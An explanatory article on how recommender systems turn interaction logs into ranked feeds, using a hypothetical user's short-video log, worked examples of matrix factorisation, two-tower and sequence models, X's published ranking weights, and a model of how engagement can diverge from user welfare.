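# How recommender systems represent their users: interaction logs, beliefs and welfare

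## What a recommender records about a person and what it leaves out

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large stock a particular person will see, and ranks them. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) lists a recommender's inputs as the person's past behaviour, other attributes of the person, and features of the items. Social media feeds, news apps, music and video streaming, online shops and advertising all use recommenders. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, so it is useful when nobody could have typed one, as with news that broke an hour ago.

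Most large systems follow roughly the steps described in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a paper by a group that included staff of Meta, Google and Spotify. First, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast program then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, share it, linger on it and so on. The system combines these predictions into one score, usually by a weighted sum, and sorts the candidates by it. The formula for that score is the ranking objective. Many systems then compare the top items with each other so that a single topic does not fill the screen.

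Engagement is the usual word for the actions that the model predicts. It covers anything a user does with an item, including passive behaviour such as lingering over a post or letting a video run. Stray and colleagues' definition adds the condition that platforms pick behaviours they think correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. The strength of that correlation is an open question and differs between behaviours.

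### Ten lines from a log

A recommender model learns to predict users' actions from the interaction log, the stored record of what the system showed each user and what the user did. In *KuaiRecV2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) released 484 million lines of such a log from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Each line has a user number, an item number, a timestamp in milliseconds, the length of the video, how long it played and eight yes-or-no labels: long view, like, follow, forward, comment, search, profile visit and "hate" (explicit negative feedback). The 124,000 users in the sample averaged about 3,900 lines each over 30 days, or about 130 a day. The sample excludes light users, those with fewer than 100 interactions. Other platforms collect similar data. X's ranking model uses a user's likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases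 Timeline Algorithm*.

Imagine a user called Marta, who opens a short-video app just after half past midnight. Her log for the next eight minutes, with the fields of the Kuaishou data, might run like this:

| Line | Start | Video | Length | Play time | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00:31:04 | Dog on a skateboard | 15 s | 31 s | long view, like |
| 2 | 00:31:35 | How to sharpen a kitchen knife | 42 s | 3 s | none |
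| 3 | 00:31:38 | "Magnesium cures migraine" | 95 s | 95 s | long view, profile visit |
| 4 | 00:33:33 | The city council's budget explained | 180 s | 12 s | none |
| 5 | 00:33:45 | Passenger shouts at airline staff | 38 s | 80 s | long view |
| 6 | 00:35:05 | Drivers argue over a parking space | 52 s | 52 s | long view, comment |
| 7 | 00:36:22 | A friend sings a cover song | 60 s | 9 s | like |
| 8 | 00:36:31 | More on magnesium, another speaker | 70 s | 66 s | long view, search |
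| 9 | 00:38:17 | Neighbours quarrel over a hedge | 45 s | 45 s | long view |
| 10 | 00:39:02 | Shoppers fight over a television | 40 s | 6 s | hate |

A real log identifies each video by an item number instead of a title, and a separate file describes the video with tags and a list of numbers computed from its content. Otherwise, the log contains only what the table shows. The ten videos played for a total of 399 seconds, including 183 on strangers quarrelling, 161 on magnesium and 12 on the council budget. A model trained on this log would probably recommend another video of a quarrel to Marta.

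The log is an inexact record even of behaviour, although it measures time in milliseconds. During line 5, Marta put the phone down to look for her charger and the clip looped, so the log shows 80 seconds of watching time for a 38-second clip. This would count as a positive example in *KuaiRec* (2022), an earlier dataset from the same app, where the threshold is a watching time of more than twice the video's length. Kuaishou's own analysts recommended that threshold as a strong sign of preference.

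Clicks are also ambiguous, because what a click means depends on the screen. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two layouts in the Kuaishou app. One is a two-column grid of thumbnails, where a user has to tap a video to watch it, so the tap is a sign of interest. The other is a single column where videos start automatically, so viewing time serves as the signal instead. The dataset nevertheless has one field for clicks, which *UniRank* (2026) describes as recording a tap in the grid and a "valid play" in the single column. Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) list a view as evidence of exposure only.

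Researchers divide the signals in a log into implicit and explicit feedback. The system infers implicit feedback from things the user did for other reasons, such as playing a video, skipping it or visiting a profile. Users give explicit feedback when they mean to pass judgement, through a rating, a survey answer or a user control, which is a button or setting that changes future ranking. Kuaishou users can press "Do not recommend" or "Report" while a video plays, and *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) uses a log that records those presses. Logs can therefore contain explicit feedback, but never much of it. All ten of Marta's lines have a play time, but only two have a like and one has a "hate". *KuaiRec* dropped the like because it was too sparse to use.

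### What the ten lines leave out

Four facts about Marta have no line in the log:

- She doubted the claim about magnesium and watched in order to check it.
- A week earlier she had told a survey that she wanted fewer videos of people fighting.
- She cares about being well informed.
- She slept badly that night.

Her doubt is a belief, something she takes to be true about the world. People also have beliefs about items they have not yet seen. Marta left the council video after 12 seconds because she expected the rest to be dull, and she may have been wrong. Beliefs are easy to confuse with interests. Marta played the video on line 3 to the end, opened the speaker's profile to see whether he had any medical training, and searched for a clinical trial after line 8. A viewer who was already convinced and wanted to know the dose would have left the same labels. A training scheme that Li and colleagues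 built on the Kuaishou data counts long views as positive behaviour, searches and profile visits as interaction, and only "hate" as negative, so it would score the video the same for both viewers.

Marta's survey answer is a stated preference, which a person reports in a survey, through a control or in words. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, and those 183 seconds suggest the opposite of her answer. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, illustrates the difference by comparing the music a person claims to like with the record of what that person plays. He adds that economists value revealed preference because it is supposed to show what people want regardless of what they say. For example, people say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger. But a revealed preference is only a choice among the options a person noticed.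 Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, contrast it with a considered preference, the choice a person would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Marta's survey answer may be closer to her considered preference, but it may also be what she thinks a sensible person would say.

Line 10 complicates the contrast because the "hate" label is a stated preference that did reach the log. But the label applies to one video, while her survey answer was about the whole feed. Surveys can also be item-level, as when Facebook asked users whether a post was worth their time, or user-level, covering someone's whole experience, attitudes or life. Platforms give either kind to a small fraction of their users.

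Both sorts of preference are evidence about utility, which is how much an item is worth to the user, whether or not anything measures it. Engagement is too, but some lines in Marta's log show that it can be weak evidence. Three seconds of the knife video showed her what angle to hold the blade at, which was all she wanted. The clip that looped while she hunted for the charger was worth nothing to her. Her like on line 7 was explicit feedback, but she gave it to a friend, after nine seconds of a song she had heard him practise all month.

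Values are broader than a liking for an item. Stray and colleagues borrow a definition from design research, which describes values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Marta's wish to be well informed is one such value, though after midnight tiredness overrode it. It was also why she checked the magnesium claim, so any trace it left in the log looks like an interest in magnesium videos. Values about public affairs are even harder to see. Lazar and colleagues point out that people may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate, but that no single click would signal this.

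Marta's bad night bears on her welfare, or wellbeing, which is how well her life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes welfare from health, which is plausibly only a part of it; from happiness, which in everyday speech often means a passing feeling of contentment; and from moral goodness, since a gift to charity can be good without being good for the giver. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, the fulfilment of desires or a list of goods such as friendship, but lost sleep probably counts against Marta on any of these views. Satisfaction with a video is at most a small part of welfare, so she may have enjoyed the quarrel over the hedge and still have been worse off for watching it at that hour.

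A sleep tracker would record that Marta slept badly, but it would not show the effect of the app. That effect is the difference between the night she had and the night she would have had without the videos, and the tracker can record only the first. She may have opened the app because she already could not sleep, in which case she might have had a bad night anyway.

### The case against behaviourism

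*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) is an early statement of the complaint that recommenders rely too much on what people do and too little on what they say. It uses the term "behaviourism" for three habits in the field. Developers preferred implicit feedback to ratings. They judged systems mainly by A/B tests of user activity (randomised experiments in which two groups get different versions), rather than also asking users about their experience. When a user's stated preference conflicted with their behaviour, developers ignored the stated preference.

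Ekstrand and Willemsen granted that there were good reasons for the habits. Implicit feedback is plentiful, requires no effort from users and predicts their future behaviour very well. They cited Xavier Amatriain, who had worked on recommendation at Netflix, for the view that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". They were interested in the exceptions, such as a person who wants to eat better or use less energy, or one whose social feed has filled up with posts that she reads only to be annoyed. They also took an example from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company mainly measured whether people watched films, which doesn't distinguish between a viewer who gets value from the service and one who is addicted to it.

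They argued that a user who says one thing and does another may not understand her own desires, in which case the system should ignore what she says and follow what she does. Or she may be dissatisfied with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behaviour will reinforce what she wants to stop. Marta should get more quarrels under the first reading and fewer under the second, but her log is the same either way. More entries of the same kind would help predict what she plays next, but not determine which reading is right. Some other pattern in her behaviour might, such as whether she keeps returning to the app over the following months, but someone would have to assume what returning means.

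The position paper offers thin evidence that listening to users gives better recommendations. Its only example is Buzzr, a news recommender that did better when it took account of the feeds its users had subscribed to. The paper's diagnosis has held up better than its evidence. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says the dominant way of evaluating recommenders still treats behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) go further in *Like It or Not*. They argue that recommender researchers justify their work by claiming that it estimates people's preferences and that satisfying preferences is good for people, but have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

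A log of someone's choices is sometimes a good guide to what they want and what is best for them. On line 1, Marta played the skateboarding dog twice and pressed like. She would have said she enjoyed it if anyone had asked, and it took only half a minute, so the behaviour, the stated preference and the utility all agree. Some critics make a broader claim than this allows. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI about an essay by three researchers, gives the essay's message as the claim that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. The log is a poor guide on line 3, but the labels don't distinguish that case from line 1, so we still need to know when a record of behaviour represents the person well.

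## From click history to ranked feed

To rank the candidates for Marta, a trained model condenses her log into a list of numbers, called the user embedding, and uses it to estimate how she would react to each candidate. People at the company decide how much each reaction counts in the ranking objective.

### Matrix factorisation

Before training starts, engineers must decide which lines of the log count as successes. *GoalRank* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a ranking model for Kuaishou, counts a video as a positive example if the user watched more than 85% of it. By this rule, Marta's ten lines become six ones and four zeros. The ones are the dog, both magnesium videos and three of the four quarrels, including the clip that looped. Her friend's song gets a zero because she stopped it after nine seconds, even though she pressed like.

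Now picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every video. Almost all of its cells are empty, since nobody has seen more than a sliver of the stock. Matrix factorisation is an older method for filling them in, and Zhang and colleagues still use it in their offline tests to pick 50 candidates per user. It gives every user and every video a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a cell, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, an operation known as the dot product. Real vectors have dozens or hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose training has given Marta the vector (1.0, 0.8):

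| Video | Vector | Dot product with Marta's vector | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours quarrel over a hedge | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.98 | 1 |
| "Magnesium cures migraine" | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.90 | 1 |
| The city council's budget explained | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.26 | 0 |
| Wedding guests come to blows | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.88 | not yet shown |

The first number in each vector seems to stand for quarrels and the second for health, but nobody assigned those meanings. They emerged because the same people tended to watch the same videos. Marta has never seen the wedding video, and its vector comes from other users who watched both it and the quarrel over the hedge. As Stray and colleagues note, most recommender algorithms work by finding such patterns across users, so the 0.88 depends on other users' behaviour as well as hers.

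Training begins with random numbers and adjusts them step by step to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the log. For matrix factorisation the standard loss is

loss = Σ (r − p·q)² + λ (Σ |p|² + Σ |q|²)

where r is the one or zero in the log, p is the user's vector, q is the video's vector, and the first sum runs over all the pairs in the log. The λ term penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting a handful of lines too closely. For the three videos that Marta has seen, the squared errors are 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.0676, so the council video accounts for most of her share of the loss. Some versions also enter a weak zero for every video a user has never watched. They thereby treat it as mild evidence of dislike that the system never showed her something.

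### Two towers

Matrix factorisation looks vectors up in a table, so a newly uploaded video has no vector. A two-tower model replaces the table with two neural networks. One computes the user's vector from the user's features and history, and the other computes an item's vector from the item's features.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses this design to find posts by accounts that a user doesn't follow. According to the documentation of its "For You" feed (X, 2026), a user tower encodes the user's features and engagement history, a candidate tower encodes posts, and a search finds the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's embedding. The small version of the model that X publicly released has 256 numbers in each embedding.

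Training usually takes the form of a multiple-choice question: which of the videos in this batch did the user watch? The loss is

loss = −ln ( exp(u·v⁺) / Σ exp(u·v) )

where u is the user's vector, v⁺ belongs to the video that the user watched, and the sum covers every video in the batch. Suppose the dot products are 2 for the video Marta watched and 1 and 0 for two others. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If the video she watched had come last, with a dot product of 0, its probability would have been 0.09 and the loss 2.41. The wrong answers are typically videos from other users' logs, which Marta may never have had the chance to turn down.

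The system can compute the vectors of all posts in advance, which makes the search fast enough for a very large collection. The drawback is that the model combines information about the user and the post only in a single dot product at the end. Platforms therefore tend to use two-tower models only to find candidates.

### Sequence models

The newest large systems process the log in order, much as a language model processes text. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design of this kind at Meta, called a "generative recommender". Its network, HSTU, is related to the transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each earlier entry influences the next prediction.

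The input alternates between items and actions. Marta's would begin with the dog, then "long view, like", then the knife video, then "no action", then the magnesium video, and so on. To rank a candidate, the system appends it to the end of the sequence, and the model predicts what the next action would be. A small additional network splits this into separate predictions for several kinds of action. The usual loss for a yes-or-no action is

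loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the user did it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model had given a long view a probability of 0.9 for the magnesium video and 0.6 for the council budget. Marta watched the one and left the other, so the losses are 0.11 and 0.92. The training loss adds up such terms over all lines and all kinds of action, and a single pass through the history yields a prediction at every step.

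The same architecture can also find candidates by predicting the next item. Training then usually uses the multiple-choice loss from the two-tower model. Zhai and colleagues count the next item as a right answer only if the user responded to it positively, so line 10, where Marta pressed "hate", would supply no target.

Zhai and colleagues also removed the normalisation from attention. A standard transformer divides a fixed total of attention over the whole history, so three videos of quarrels out of ten look much like 300 out of 1,000. They made the change because the number of related items in a history is a strong sign of how intense a preference is, and the model has to predict intensities such as time spent. On synthetic data, their version put the right item in its top ten suggestions 8.9% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the standard one.

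In A/B tests on a platform with billions of users, the full 1.5-trillion-parameter system improved the main metrics by 12.4%. Its quality also kept rising as training compute increased a thousandfold, whereas most older industrial models had stopped benefiting from more compute. Other companies have since taken similar approaches. X adapted its ranking model from the code of Grok-1, a language model, and reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and relies on the transformer to infer relevance from the user's engagement history. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) cites Kuaishou's OneRec family of generative recommenders alongside Meta's design.

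### Two people with the same log

Each of these models learns to predict log entries, whether a completed view, the next video or the next action. None of their loss functions has a term for why the user acted.

Suppose that Viktor, who believes in magnesium and wanted to know the dose, has left the same ten lines in the log as Marta. Matrix factorisation then gives him the same embedding as her. With the video vectors held fixed, the part of the loss that involves Marta's vector depends only on her ones and zeros and the videos they belong to, and it has exactly one lowest point as long as λ is above zero. Viktor's part of the loss is the same function, so it has the same lowest point. A network that computes the embedding from the log also gives them both the same embedding, because the same input gives the same output.

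Some systems also store a learned set of numbers, called an embedding, for each account. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the code that X published in August 2026, found that X represents a viewer by an embedding together with recent interactions. Marta's and Viktor's numbers could differ because of older behaviour or the random values that training started from, but they would still contain no information about why either of them watched.

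This result applies only to users with identical logs, and two real logs of any length are hardly ever identical. The differences can reveal why users acted as they did. If doubters tend to move on to videos by doctors and believers to videos by supplement sellers, a model that predicts the next video well must have some internal trace of that difference. But training preserves the trace only as far as it helps to predict actions. Marta and Viktor will get the same feed until one of them does something the other doesn't, which may take a while if the feed never shows them a video they would react to differently.

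Inputs from outside the log can separate Marta and Viktor sooner. Zhai and colleagues insert slowly changing facts about the user into the sequence, such as demographics, languages, communities and the creators they follow. If Marta follows a hospital and Viktor follows a vitamin shop, their embeddings will differ. This helps, but it works by grouping each of them with similar people, who may not share their beliefs about magnesium.

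A system can also look at what is in the video. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *NEXT*, a project at Meta, that short-video recommenders fit engagement logs well but often miss what should logically come next. For example, someone who watches "Part 1" may never see "Part 2". Their model analyses a video's frames, speech and on-screen text, then writes a search query for what a viewer would probably want next, such as an answer or an outcome. It then checks whether the search results follow on from the original video. The system also uses some behaviour as direct evidence of intent. For instance, it treats a search soon after a video as a sign that the viewer is missing some information, which is a fair reading of Marta's search after line 8.

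The system does the compute-heavy reasoning in advance and stores the result as a link from one video to the next. At viewing time, it only checks that the user engaged positively and looks up the link. Adding these links to a large social media recommender raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. This approach describes the magnesium video better, but Marta and Viktor would get the same follow-up.

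The most direct remedy is to ask users, since one survey question could distinguish a doubter from a believer. But platforms survey few users and have to predict everyone else's answers, partly from the log, so the original problem remains for two users who were never asked.

### The weighted sum

The ranking model's output for each candidate is a row of probabilities. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen, among them the chances that the viewer will like the post, reply, repost it, click, linger, follow the author, press "not interested", or block, mute or report. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

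score = Σ weight × P(action)

Suppose a recommender is ranking two candidate posts for a viewer. Post A is a provocative opinion about cyclists, and post B is a photo of a friend's new kitchen. The model predicts that the viewer will like A with probability 0.05 and reply to it with probability 0.10. For B, the probabilities are 0.15 for a like and 0.02 for a reply.

| | Post A | Post B | Order |
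|---|---|---|---|
| Like weight 1, reply weight 10 | 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.05 | 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 | A first |
| Like weight 1, reply weight 1 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17 | B first |

Both rows use the same viewer and the same predictions, and differ only in the weights. If w is the weight of a reply relative to a like, the order flips at w = 1.25, where 0.05 + 0.10w equals 0.15 + 0.02w. Above that value, the opinion about cyclists ranks higher. No amount of data about the viewer could determine what w should be, because the log records that people like and reply but not what either is worth to them. The weight is also the same whether a person replies in delight or in anger.

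X published its real weights in its open code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a Russian news report. The August figures below come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing firm's transcription of the code. The December figures come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by an X user who goes through every release. The last two columns divide each weight by the weight of a like at the time.

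| Predicted action | August | December | August, in likes | December, in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

Doubling every weight would not change the order of the sums, so only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. Between August and December, the penalty for "not interested" became smaller relative to a like, because its raw weight grew by 29% while the weight of a like grew by 42%. Mick reports that the penalty increased, which is true only of the raw weight.

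In August, an ordinary reply had a weight of 5, ten times that of a like, as in the first row of the example. The ratio was 54 in 2023, when Twitter first published ranking code. A reply was then worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* cites a comment in the code showing that the weights also allow for how often each action happens, so they aren't simply a list of what X values. Few people copy links, so the predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to have any effect. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a copied link and a 5% chance of a like, the two terms are nearly equal under August's weights, at 0.02 and 0.025. The formula also uses the probability that this particular viewer will report the post,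 and doesn't count the reports or likes the post has already received. The article therefore corrects a claim, which circulated after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes.

Explicit feedback can weigh heavily in such a formula. Suppose Marta used X, and the model predicted that she would watch a clip of a quarrel for 45 seconds, with a 2% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of replying. Under August's weights, which counted each second of viewing as 0.004, these terms add up to 0.18 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.29. A predicted chance of only 0.7% that she would press "not interested" is enough to cancel all of that. The sum is rough, because the effect of viewing time also depends on how the model scales its predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written about the 2023 code, advises users to improve their feeds by spending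 some time on negative feedback, and even this rough sum supports that advice. However, most people seldom press the button, so the model has few examples from which to predict when they would.

X adjusts the sum to get the final score. In the August code, it multiplies the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. X can also raise one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, so that new accounts have some chance of being seen. It has begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says predicted replies no longer count towards the ranking of posts labelled as fishing for replies, although Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this was on.

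A sum over single posts also ignores how the items in a feed affect one another. There are about 11 billion ways to choose and order six videos from 50 candidates, too many to score one by one. Zhang and colleagues train a reward model to predict users' feedback on a whole list. Several simpler rankers each produce a list, the reward model rates these lists, and the main model learns to favour those rated highly relative to the others.

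The comparison subtracts the group's average rating from each list's rating, divides by the standard deviation and turns the results into target probabilities. If three lists had predicted watch times of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, the targets would be about 6%, 21% and 72%. The main model then learns to match these targets using cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as before. This step uses no hand-set weights on single posts, but someone still has to choose what the reward model predicts. Zhang and colleagues give watch time and interactions as examples.

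### Who sets the weights

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) separates the possible meanings of "the platform maximises engagement" into four levels. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff of seven large platforms.

| Level | What it governs | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals of the company or a whole team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
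| Holdback objective | A team's results over 6 to 12 months, compared with users who did not get its new features | Change in daily users, views and quality |
| Launch objective | Whether to release one feature, after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality |
| Value function objective | The order of posts in the feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

The weights are in the bottom row, and X's table includes no other part of the hierarchy. The levels above explain why each weight has its value. An engineer who wants to raise the reply weight from 5 to 6 runs an A/B test for two weeks. If the launch measures look good, the platform releases the change to everyone except a small holdback group. Months later, the team compares the two groups to see whether its changes have together increased the number of people who come back, the sort of figure managers report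 as a company goal. A platform can therefore rank by predicted replies because replies seem to bring people back, even if no one there cares about replies for their own sake.

Ideally a company would calculate the weights that maximise retention. Cunningham and colleagues call this a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Experiments have to be large and long to detect an effect on retention, and there are far too many combinations of weights to test. Fifteen weights with three possible values each give more than 14 million combinations, and a full ranking formula often has hundreds more terms and adjustments. Past data are plentiful but misleading. People who reply a lot also return a lot, perhaps because they are sociable, in which case showing everyone more posts that provoke replies would do little to increase retention.

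The choice of weights depends partly on rules of thumb. Workshop participants thought that actions which take more time, effort or intent are better signs that a user will return. By this rule, a long comment counts for more than a short one, and following an author counts for more than a like. The rule is based on the participants' experience rather than a published measurement, but X's weights for likes, replies and follows fit it.

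Weights can also vary with the subject of a post. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when scoring political posts, according to press reports cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the opinion about cyclists were classed as political, its score in the example would fall from 1.05 to 0.05, and the kitchen post would rank above it.

### What engagement ranking does to use

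The best evidence that engagement ranking increases engagement comes from experiments that remove it. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order. Over the next three months these users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to Guess and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. An earlier Facebook experiment had found a drop of only 3% after ten days, but time spent was still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

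Most of the public figures are about how much people use a service, measured by time spent and posts seen. There is less public evidence on retention, which is whether people keep choosing to open the service. Several platforms told the workshop that users in their long-running chronological groups also returned substantially less, and that the gap persisted for months or years.

These experiments compare two whole feeds, so they can't isolate the effect of the engagement predictions. The ordinary feed also contained terms for quality. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and some people may have left for that reason. The chronological feeds also had their own filters. Authors would probably post differently if a whole network switched to chronological order, but these tests couldn't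 detect that because they changed only the viewers' feeds. Still, the direction of the effect is the same on three platforms, and I know of no serious reason to doubt it.

The kind of engagement a platform ranks by also matters. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos to maximise clicks, which rewards a misleading title as much as a good video. It then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, so YouTube would have rejected the change if its launch test had measured only clicks, but it reported that retention rose in the long term.

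In two further cases, a two-week test would have favoured the feed that people ended up using less. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

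Companies with long holdbacks can catch such mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer retention to clicks as a goal. But retention is still a measure of behaviour, so a user who visits every night counts as a success even if she wishes she could stop.

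## When behaviour misleads about what people want

The case for ranking by clicks and the case for ranking by retention rest on the same argument. It comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson gave an early version in 1938. Applied to a feed, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose what they want.
2. The log records what they choose.
3. So a feed that maximises the choices in the log gives people what they want.

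The second premise is nearly true. Better measurement could fix errors such as the clip that looped while Marta looked for her charger, but it couldn't help if the first premise were false. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has almost emptied a bowl of potato chips. She may love chips and want more, or she may hope the host will take the bowl away, but the host sees the same nearly empty bowl in both cases.

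In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) identify two assumptions in the first premise: that each user has a single utility function, which scores every option by how much it benefits her, and that she always picks the option with the highest score. Kleinberg and colleagues worked out what happens to a feed when a user has two sets of preferences and sometimes acts on the wrong one.

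### Two selves and a stream of videos

Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. A session is a stream of items, and after each one the user either goes on or leaves. The impulsive self reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user moves to the next item without considering whether to stop. The reflective self decides only when the item has no such appeal. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that leaving may be hard.

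Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another. They call it "span".
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is what the user would get from spending the same time on something else.

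Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8 for Marta. Each video she wants gives her a net gain of v − W = 1. After each video she has a one in five chance of having had enough, so she wants 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 videos on average. This first phase of the session is therefore worth 5 to her on average.

The second phase begins when she has had enough. If the last video hooked her, which has probability p, she watches another. The chance of a second extra video is p², of a third p³, and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) extra videos on average. Each gives her nothing and still costs her W. Putting the two phases together gives

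expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is below zero, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. Here is what happens to Marta as the videos become more moreish and nothing else changes:

| p | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
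| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who raised p in small steps would see Marta's sessions double in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a heavy user who one day announces that she is deleting her account. They also prove that when only p varies, the value of p that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero utility.

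### Why session length cannot settle it

Sessions also get longer when the videos get better. If p stays at zero and the span rises instead, Marta takes longer to have had enough. At q = 5/6 she watches six videos and gets a utility of 6. At q = 8/9 she watches nine and gets a utility of 9. A nine-video session therefore gives her a utility of 9 if the videos have improved, but 1 if they have become more moreish. An A/B test that measures session length gives the same result in both cases.

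This difficulty would exist even without a profit motive. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to maximise its users' utility. It can observe how long people stay but not what they get out of it, so it treats time spent as a sign of utility and picks whatever lengthens the session. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed from a user's own activity would make the same mistake. Profit may well make the problem worse, but a platform that gave up advertising would still have to infer what its users want from what they do.

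Engagement and utility can diverge even when users don't act on impulse. Suppose Marta wants to learn how to sharpen a knife. One clear video, with perhaps a second to check the angle, might have v = 3 and q = 0.5, so she would watch two videos and get a utility of 4. With a drawn-out series that has v = 1.3 and q = 0.9, she would watch ten videos and get a utility of 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value, as the series does.

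It would be wrong to conclude that a platform should drive moreishness down to zero. What hooks people is often also more enjoyable, so p and v may rise together. Suppose that v = 2 + 0.8p, with W and q as before:

| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4.2 |
| about 0.90 | about 13.6 | 0 |

An engineer's changes that lengthen Marta's sessions benefit her up to p = 0.5 and harm her beyond it. Her session length keeps rising smoothly through that point.

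The revealed-preference argument works when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, because the most engaging feed is then close to the best one. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1 and every kind of video is worth 2, choosing by session length lowers the user's welfare by at most about 0.22. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. In practice, a platform has to work out which of its content is like this.

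### Regret, breaks and haste

The 2022 paper contains no data on real users, but several later studies are relevant to it. One of its suggestions was to ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model, the gap between the intended and actual length of a session is p/(1 − p). Someone who wanted five videos and watched nine has a gap of four, which implies p = 0.8. The gap should matter more than the session's length, since a long session that the user wanted is no loss to her.

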